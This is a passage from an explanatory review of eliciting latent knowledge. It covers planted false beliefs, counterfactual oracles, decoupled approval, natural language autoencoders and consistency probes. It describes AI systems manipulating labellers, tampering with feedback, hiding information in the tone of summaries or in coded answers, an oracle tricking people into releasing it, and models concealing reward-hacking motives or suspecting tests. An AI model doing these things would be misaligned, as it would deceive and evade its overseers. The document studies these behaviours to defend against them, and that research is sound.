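The false belief makes the first simulator far worse than the translator, but a corrected simulator is still the simplest reporter of the three. Every label on a night video is evidence against the false belief, so more training data speeds up the correction. Planting many false beliefs would make them harder to correct, but each would have to affect enough labels to matter. The simulator Christiano built from labellers' general expectations might not be affected, since it can learn those expectations from the labels.

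A false belief would last longer if no training label contradicted it. Developers could, for example, lead a model to believe that labellers always discover what really happened in the vault, using methods no thief can interfere with. This belief fits every label in the training set, because developers keep only cases in which the labellers are right. When a thief puts up a screen, a simulator with this belief predicts that the labeller will know the diamond is gone. To predict the label, it has to work out from the predictor's state what really happened, which is what a direct translator does.

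The o3 results show that planting a belief about the grader can improve behaviour, since the late checkpoint broke far fewer promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But it would presumably go back to breaking promises if it stopped believing this. Similarly, a simulator that believes labellers are all-knowing would give false answers as soon as it worked out that they can be fooled, and a model trained on human writing has a great deal of evidence that they can.

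### How deep planted beliefs go

Both uses depend on how firmly a model holds what it learns from invented documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They asked whether a planted fact affected related tasks, whether it survived challenges, and whether the model's activations represented it the same way as normally learned facts. For example, they planted the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), then checked whether it affected the model's answers when it wrote code for a smart oven and estimated a bakery's maintenance costs.

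Stating a false fact in the prompt affected such tasks too, but models often gave it up under pressure. Models finetuned on documents mostly kept it, even when the researchers told them that they had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also kept it through four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, though the researchers tested only up to about 1,200 tokens.

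How well planting a fact worked depended on how plausible the fact was. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a classifier on its activations to pick out the false ones.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the classifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | No |
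| An event the training data covers | A golfer turned down a rival tour in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| A technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| A claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A model can also hold a planted belief in one situation and not in another. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. A model has no reason to doubt that a particular company's labellers dislike night videos, much as it has no reason to doubt a claim about a recent event. The belief that no thief can ever deceive a labeller would help most, but it is probably the hardest to plant because it is closer to the false law of gravity.

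*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a finetuned model might only be playing a role, and that its beliefs may change with the context. The paper adds that checking whether a planted belief took hold requires much the same methods as checking any other belief of a model. This is circular for a reporter, because developers would plant a false belief to help them find out what a model really thinks, but would need to find out what it really thinks to know whether the planting had worked.

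A model may state a planted belief correctly without acting on it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), a set of notes from Apollo Research, describes this as one of the main obstacles. Models recalled the planted facts when asked directly but ignored them on practical tasks. Writing documents closer to the tasks helped, as did leaving out the ordinary web text that others mix in, though Slocum and colleagues had found that leaving it out makes a planted fact easier to recognise as false. The finetuning also caused between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses to trail off into nonsense, and made some models do worse on general benchmarks. The documents can also contain clues that they are invented. At one point the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Apollo's documents.

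There is less evidence on how planted beliefs survive later training. A commenter on Apollo's notes reported that a 120-billion-parameter model still acted on planted knowledge after later finetuning, with no loss of ability. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash that follows earlier evidence that documents given before chat training affect how a model generalises from that training. Højmark and colleagues saw some erosion in the reverse case, where models learned a preference first and then trained on invented documents. Their three models chose the party they had learned to please 67% to 72% of the time before the documents and 37% to 46% afterwards, although each still favoured that party most. Training a reporter would be a harsher test than any of these if the labels directly contradicted the planted belief.

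Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false facts without finetuning a new model for each one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about invented facts. Each document followed a special tag containing a short statement of its fact. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. The model gave up its beliefs under pressure more readily than models finetuned on a single fact.

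With such a tag, developers could change what a model believes about its labellers from one prompt to the next, instead of training 36 copies of every checkpoint. But Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their models believed facts about their own situation, because a model may only be going along with what it reads. Who grades a model is one such fact. The two also expect more capable models to notice more often that a planted fact conflicts with what they know. Slocum and colleagues found the opposite trend in their tests: finetuning on documents worked better on larger models and still worked on models that knew about the technique.

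### What deceiving a model costs

Developers control almost everything a model sees, so it has few ways to check what they tell it. Researchers already test models in many invented situations. If models learn that developers also plant false beliefs in them, they have good reason to doubt true statements too. This could matter if developers ever want to make a deal with an AI, such as offering it something in return for evidence that its goals differ from theirs. An AI that suspected another experiment might refuse an honest offer. If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, deceiving them may also be wrong in itself.

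Developers could limit the damage by never deceiving models about deals, or by reserving a fixed phrase for statements they guarantee to be true and blocking outsiders from using it. They could also tell models that some of what they have learned about a subject is false, without saying which parts. Doing this for beliefs about labellers would undo much of the benefit of planting them, because a simulator that distrusted the documents would rely more on the labels.

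Developers measuring reward-seeking need to plant the false belief only in copies they can delete after the test. To prevent simulation, they would have to maintain it in the reporter that people rely on, for as long as people use it. So the people asking the reporter whether the diamond is safe would have to keep it misinformed about themselves.

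## Keeping the labeller from seeing the prediction

If a labeller reads the reporter's answer before writing the label, the reporter can match the label either by predicting what the labeller would have written anyway or by persuading the labeller to agree. Hiding the answer from the labeller is meant to prevent persuasion, which the designs described so far do not target because they are aimed at prediction.

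*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls it "feedback tampering" when an AI influences the feedback that trains its reward function. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) considers this especially worrying for systems that talk to people, because language is a good tool for manipulating judgment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) says that a small minority of users could encourage harmful answers, for instance by rewarding a model for confirming their biases.

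A model can persuade its labellers when they judge its own answers, as they would under Christiano's proposal to penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than another. It can also persuade them when developers keep collecting labels from people who use the model at work. It cannot persuade labellers who finished their work before it existed.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank trains a model to forecast whether a reviewer will mark a payment as fraud. Working alone, the reviewer marks 20% of payments of a certain kind. After reading a forecast, the reviewer follows it, marking 5% of these payments when the forecast is 5% and 95% when it is 95%. The bank's software accepts forecasts from 5% to 95%.

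Let *p* be the forecast and *r* the share of payments the reviewer marks. The average squared-error loss is *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*². The share *r* equals *p* when the reviewer reads the forecast and stays at 20% when nobody reads it.

| Forecast | Average loss if the reviewer reads it | Average loss if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
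| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.7225 |

Every forecast the reviewer reads comes true, so accuracy is no reason to prefer 20%. Extreme forecasts have the lowest loss because they make the reviewer more predictable. Training that tries out forecasts and reinforces the ones that score well, as reinforcement learning does, would therefore reward the model for steering the reviewer. It would reward 5% and 95% equally, although the reviewer would clear almost everybody after reading 5% and accuse almost everybody after reading 95%. Training that treats each label as fixed would not push the model towards the extremes, but it would not bring a model back to 20% either.

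This can happen even when a forecast doesn't come exactly true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that scoring a system on accuracy rewards it for making the world more predictable in any way it can.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The lowest loss in the right-hand column of the table is at 20%, which suggests a remedy. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a training scheme that uses only cases like those in that column. They define an oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assumed that at least one possible answer would trick people into releasing the oracle, and that it would get the highest possible reward for escaping.

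In their scheme, the system occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it. An automated process then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the answer, and *S* a scoring rule whose average is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle maximises

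E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erased]

and its best answer is *o* = E[*F* | erased]. Nobody reads an erased answer, so *F* cannot depend on *o* in the cases that count. Persuading people to release the oracle earns nothing, because people read only answers that have already been given a reward of zero. This is called a counterfactual oracle, because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

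In the fraud example, the best forecast is 20% no matter how rarely the bank erases forecasts, as long as it doesn't score the ones the reviewer reads. If the bank erased 1% of forecasts but scored all of them, a forecast of 5% would have an average loss of about 0.049, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20%.

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains why a fixed reward has this effect. Someone certain that a coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds. So would someone who receives the same fixed sum whenever it lands heads, because the bet then makes no difference to them. In the same way, an oracle that gets zero for every answer people read behaves as if every answer were going to be erased. This works only if the oracle can't affect the chance of erasure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion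 by tracing causes: what happens after people read an answer has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. (Wentworth's planner has no incentive to fake held-out sensors for much the same reason.)

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but not when people saw them. This was the intended result, because the network was forecasting what the companies would make if nobody saw the forecasts.

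Automated scoring limits which questions people can ask. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if people test the treatment after an erasure. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The same problem could arise by accident if two companies forecast the same thing and erased different cases.

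### Labelling a random sample

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translated the idea into ordinary machine learning. While the model is in use, developers would randomly select cases for people to label. The labellers could see the question but not the model's answer, which only the program that calculates the loss would read.

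Christiano had already described this scheme in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The model answers every case, and then a random draw decides which ones people will label. If the model can't predict the draw, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a model that does well on them should do well on all of them. People need to label only a small share.

This guarantee requires a random sample, but the SmartVault developers label only easy cases. A random sample would include thefts that fool the labeller. If the developers discarded doubtful cases, the sample would no longer be random, and it would still include the most convincing thefts, because the labeller would not doubt them.

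In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine calculates the loss, and a capable model might tamper with that machine. Christiano replied that gradient descent does not reward such tampering, so the danger lies in the goals the model happens to acquire. Wei Dai came to think the problem was harder than he had first assumed. Even a model whose goal was to match the true label might try to change the label, so developers would need a model that ignores any influence it has.

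### Predictions that people need to read

A counterfactual forecast can mislead the people who use it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the forecast assumes nobody will read it, so once people have read it, it describes a situation that no longer holds. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, one company would make 6 if nobody read a forecast, but the forecast that would come true after people read it is 10.5.

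More than one forecast may come true if people see it. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. An oracle that picks one is making a decision about her company, and a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to pick. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead, chosen by a fixed rule so that the probability of success stays inside the range whichever part of it readers believe. One version of the rule gives the startup a range of 10% to 90%, which tells the founder little, though it leaves the oracle no choice to make.

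Another option is to forecast separately for each response people might make. For example, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that a forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. Forecasting the cases with and without distancing avoids the problem if the forecast affects cases only through that decision. But they prove that the usual scoring rules can fail to reward correct forecasts, and propose special rules.

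These objections matter less for training a reporter, because developers want labels from people whom the reporter has not influenced. A founder, by contrast, needs to know what will happen after investors have read the forecast.

### Judging an answer other than the one acted on

Sometimes people have to see what a model proposes to judge it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the model draws two actions independently and carries out one of them, and the person scores the other. Training changes only the probability of the scored action.

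Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1 and a manipulative one 0, but carrying out the manipulative action adds 10 to the next score the person gives. If the person scores the action that the model carried out, manipulation gets 10 and honesty gets 1. If the model instead draws one action to carry out and another, independently, for the person to score, and chooses each kind half the time, the extra 10 raises both average scores by 5. Honesty then gets 6 and manipulation gets 5, so training favours honesty.

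The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all possible actions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering do not work this way.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent received its feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which it could push to raise its own score. The experiments used two standard learning methods: policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly, and Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is.

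| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
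| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval training produced most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, even without decoupling. Both kinds of approval training optimise only the approval of the current step, so they didn't reward the agent for setting up later tampering. Decoupling then reduced the remaining tampering by about half or more. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

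The approver in this experiment was a network trained on the true rewards, so it could not be flattered or misled. The results therefore provide evidence about tampering with the channel that carries a judgment, but little evidence about persuading the person who makes the judgment.

### Tests on language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method at Google DeepMind. They rewarded a language model for each step separately, and the reward included an overseer's opinion of how useful the step would be later. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement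 learning, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a form of approval they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, finished the task from each summary, and the result determined the summary's score. The cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on what happens when the model carries it out.

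Under MONA, the model still has an incentive to sway the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. A reporter's answer is also a single step, and the labeller has to read it to score it. Decoupled approval could stop a reporter from gaining by influencing the labeller with one answer before they score another, but it cannot stop the answer being scored from influencing them.

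*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a trained model as the approver in a small grid world where agents could cheat by blocking a camera to score twice. In short training runs, the best trained approver produced no cheating, but its agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an ideal approver. Heath attributes the gap to too little training.

### The labeller who has read nothing

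Labellers who haven't seen the prediction can still be wrong, for example when a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera fools them. The counterfactual oracle's best answer is by definition the expected label from a labeller who hasn't seen that answer, so a perfect human simulator gets the best possible score. In the fraud example, if the reviewer misses half of all frauds, the best-scoring forecast reproduces that mistake.

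Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rule out influence more broadly by training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its answers never become a reward. They acknowledge that this does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge. Their scheme also lets developers add the observed effects of one model's answers to a later model's dataset. If the bank did this with its reviewer's decisions, the later model could learn to forecast 5% simply because its predecessor had.

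Erased cases are also scarce, and nobody can use the erased answers. If developers erase 1% of answers, they need a million questions to collect 10,000 labels, and a kind of theft that occurs once in 10,000 cases appears among the labelled cases about once per million questions.

Developers could try to avoid real erasures. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the imagined world it uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictor what would happen if its output were deleted immediately, but warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. Real erasures, however rare, provide examples of the situation the model has to predict.

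Hiding answers from labellers also takes away help they may need. The assistants and critics discussed earlier improve labels by pointing out things people would otherwise miss. Developers could hide the reporter's answer and still show labellers a critic's objections, but if they reward the critic for convincing people, it too will earn reward by persuading them of false claims.

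## Training a reporter without human labels

Even when labellers can't see a model's answers, their judgment is still the training target. Developers could instead choose a target that doesn't use human labels, such as how well another program can use the reporter's answers. Predicting a labeller would then not improve the reporter's score. But training would favour honesty only if honest answers scored best on the new target, and researchers have found dishonest answers that score as well or better on most of the targets proposed so far.

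### Rewarding answers that vary

Entrants to the 2022 contest kept human labels for the easy cases and added a reward that needed no labels. Only a direct translator distinguishes a quiet night from a theft hidden behind a screen, so developers might reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state *z* as an arbitrary random seed. The seed determines which possible world the simulator picks from P(*s* | *v*), the labeller's beliefs after seeing the video, and the simulator then describes that world. Its answers depend on *z*, but they are still guesses made from the labeller's point of view.

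Suppose nothing on camera shows whether the guard in the next room is awake, and the labeller would put the chance at 60%. The predictor can infer the answer from other evidence, and the guard is awake on 90% of nights. A direct translator's answers have 0.47 bits of entropy each. A simulator that randomly answers "awake" 60% of the time produces 0.97 bits per answer, so a reward for unpredictability favours the simulator, even though its answers are unrelated to whether the guard is awake. The simulator also fits the labels, because it always gives the labeller's answer to questions the labeller is sure about.

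One entry tried to avoid this by using the predictor's whole probability distribution over states, from which a single *z* is only a sample. Let *A* describe how the reporter's answers change as that distribution changes, and let *A*′ be the part of *A* that remains after removing every direction that also changes the predicted video. The penalty is

*R* = ‖*A*‖ / ‖*A*′‖

A simulator's answers change only when the video does, so *A*′ is close to zero and the penalty is very large. The entrants themselves found a counterexample: the predictor may already contain a model of what a person would say about any video, including videos nobody will ever see. A reporter that uses this model might depend only slightly on the actual video, as measured by *R*.

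The entrants also argued that randomly changing a simulator's answers would make it do worse on the labelled cases. This is true only if the changes affect questions that the labeller can settle, and a simulator could avoid the problem by randomizing only its answers to the other questions.

Other entrants wanted to train many reporters from different random starting points and keep those that agreed with the rest. Agreement helps only if some of the reporters are direct translators. If training favours simulators, most of the reporters will be simulators and will agree with one another.

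### Rewarding answers that help another model

The largest group of prizewinners wanted to reward useful information instead of variety, usually by having a second model guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. In some versions, the second model predicted later observations or defended the sensors instead. If the second model has limited computing power, it can't work backwards from random answers to the state that produced them, so random answers no longer earn a reward.

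The reporter can still use its answers as a code, which can carry more information than honest answers. In the example of the sleeping guard, an honest yes or no carries 0.47 bits, but an answer the reporter chooses freely can carry a full bit. Over 1,000 such questions, the code conveys up to 1,000 bits about the predictor's state, compared with 469 for honest answers.

If its answers must be consistent with one another, the reporter has to describe a complete world that the labeller would find believable, but it can still hide a message in its choice of world. If 1,024 stories are all consistent with the video, choosing one conveys 10 bits. The Alignment Research Center noted that tampering always leaves many details open, including whether any tampering occurred. A reporter might therefore say that the diamond was stolen because that answer happened to encode part of its message. This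 assumes that a reporter can encode messages this way without too much computation, which may be false.

Training the reporter to be useful to a person works even less well. Suppose developers reward answers that help someone predict the rest of the video. If the reporter truthfully says that the diamond is gone, the person will wrongly expect to see an empty pedestal, because the camera still shows the thief's film. The person will predict the video correctly if the reporter falsely says that the diamond is safe.

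Simulated worlds are another source of labels, since the program that runs a simulated vault tracks where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. A reporter could also learn to answer honestly about simulations and still imitate people when asked about the real world. If a neural network generated the simulations, finding out what was true inside them would itself require eliciting latent knowledge.

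### Turning activations into text and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method that closely resembles the proposal to have a second model guess the predictor's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a language model and make two modified copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector *h* from the original model and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild *h*. The loss is the average of

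‖*h* − reconstructor(verbalizer(*h*))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to predict the original activations from the verbalizer's texts. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, which gives a text a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. Nobody labels the activations or checks whether the texts are true.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Their finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the texts carried a good deal of information about the activations.

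### Where the first explanations came from

The researchers could not start from untrained copies, because a model that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense about it. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose, which is the crudest form of the hidden-code problem from the contest.

The researchers solved this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote short lists of what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer was then trained to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far.

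The warm start reintroduces an observer's guesses, because Claude saw the snippet but not the activations, much as the SmartVault labeller sees the video but not the predictor's state. The verbalizer therefore begins by learning to say what a well-read observer would infer from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit them by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an AI assistant, about which Claude might have had stronger preconceptions, but they did not study the biases carefully. Claude wrote its lists as short paragraphs with bold headings, and this style persisted to the end of training.

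Researchers outside Anthropic have since tested how much these guesses matter, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one experiment, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, since it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the body of the guesses, only 0.6% of the verbalizer's texts still mentioned the city after 200 steps.

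In another experiment, Claude wrote false statements related to the text. The resulting system was compared with one that had an ordinary warm start, and another Claude model judged the claims against the original text.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
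| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, though one wrote almost nothing true. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary system's text less accurate. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the text is accurate.

One possible explanation is that a few true words account for most of the result. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when asked for falsehoods, and a system whose warm start used only the closing paragraph about that word reached 0.67. Another is that false statements vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode. The experiment used a small model and 20,000 documents, and Anthropic's tools are more accurate. The same researchers report that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's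 theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about details.

### Hidden messages and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden messages by rewriting the verbalizer's texts before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising each text in two or three sentences lowered the score a lot, as expected, because summaries lose information. They found little evidence of hidden messages, though they think enough further training would probably produce them.

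These tests would catch messages hidden in wording but not messages hidden in the choice of facts, because a paraphrase keeps the facts. The verbalizer's invented details might be such messages. Given a passage on Korean history, it named a historical record, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were usually related to the subject. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, and deleting false but related claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. So some false statements help the reconstructor, perhaps because they hint at the right theme or because the two models have come to use them as signals.

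The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true, and the researchers advise readers to trust recurring themes over single details. They can check claims about the text against the text, but have no similar way to check claims about what the model believes.

The verbalizer could also do well by repeating the input. It sometimes quotes the context, but its texts are under 500 tokens and the contexts are longer, so it can't copy everything.

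### What the explanations have revealed

The best evidence that the explanations contain latent knowledge comes from cases that researchers could check another way. In one test, the prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 described a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the verbalizer's texts mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests the texts described something the model was using, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

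Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for examining activations. In both cases, the auditor could not search the data that had given the model its motive.

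This result is encouraging because the motive was to please a grader, which is close to what a human simulator does. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model being investigated, so it already had some of that model's hidden knowledge and only had to learn to put it into words. But the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, and the choice of layer mattered. When the researchers trained the tool on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network, its texts mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them.

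Anthropic has also used the tool to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested without saying so. The explanations indicated such suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The true rates are unknown, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the measured rate fell, or at least did not rise, when they made test prompts more realistic, and moved as expected when they directly altered the activations related to testing. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, however, the explanations showed suspicion less often than Claude's written reasoning did, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

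The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. The verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and may be unable to describe some of what it does contain.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was relying more heavily on this kind of tool. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitoring activations directly has become more urgent. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

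### Using consistency in place of labels

Researchers have also tried to find a model's judgment of what is true by looking for a pattern that true answers ought to follow. These methods are called unsupervised elicitation because they don't rely on being given the correct answers. One of the first was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true.

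The researchers turn each claim into two prompts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the model's activations at the end of each. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" prompts from each "Yes" activation and do the same for "No", so that the final word itself gives less away. They then train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the prompt is true. For one claim, the loss is

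[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that is consistent only because it outputs 50% for everything.

Truth fits this pattern, but so do many other things. Suppose the claim is that the diamond is in the SmartVault, but a thief has taken it and left a film playing.

| What the probe tracks | *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Loss |
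|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | 5% | 95% | 0.0025 |
| What the labeller believes | 95% | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Nothing, always undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Nothing, always confident of "true" | 95% | 95% | 1.71 |

A person who believes a claim usually disbelieves its denial, so a probe that tracks the labeller's beliefs has the same loss as one that tracks the truth. Removing the labels therefore doesn't rule out the human simulator. The loss also doesn't show which end of the probe's scale means "true", so somebody has to decide that separately.

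The solution that contrast-consistent search finds depends on what stands out most in the activations. A 2023 study led by Sebastian Farquhar showed that the method could end up tracking whether a claim agreed with a character in the prompt.

### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests were too easy. They tested several unsupervised methods, including contrast-consistent search and bootstrapping, in which a model labels examples, then labels them again with its own first labels in the prompt. They also tested probes trained on an easy task with true labels, in the hope that the probes would carry over to a harder task.

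The first challenge was a dataset in which something other than truth stands out. It contained pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, with a distracting feature added to one solution in each pair at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by at most 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by at most 2.

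Distractions that occur naturally in the data were harder to avoid. The researchers asked whether each of a set of political claims was factually correct. Every method except one that combined many probes produced answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt stated plainly what the researchers wanted.

The second challenge was unbalanced data. Developers looking for tampering will have many safe examples and few or no dangerous ones. If every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" prompt is true too, so the average "Yes" activation includes whatever marks a true statement, and subtracting that average can erase the signal developers want. As expected, contrast-consistent search did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, it did as well as usual or better when they were all wrong.

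A more realistic dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The researchers measured how often each method scored a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method 1. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. The imbalance did not affect a probe trained on the easy task of comparing numbers, because it never used the unbalanced data. That probe reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

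The third challenge was to recognise questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgments and hoped the methods would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the value judgments. They measured the share of the overall spread in scores that came from the mathematics, where 50% means equal confidence on both kinds of question. No method without the correct labels reached 60%, though some sorted right solutions from wrong ones well.

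*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, explains some of these failures. Some methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, and bootstrapping had ended up labelling every politically liberal answer correct. A coherent worldview passes a consistency test as well as a set of facts does, and a model trained on human writing has learned many such worldviews. A reporter might therefore learn to answer according to the labeller's worldview instead of the facts.

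The researchers also tried combining many probes, and training a single probe on both the consistency loss and the easy labelled task. Each sometimes helped, but no technique worked reliably on all three challenges. They did not test weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, and they concede that mixing mathematics with politics is artificial. They worry most that a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers.

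### Checking why the diamond appears

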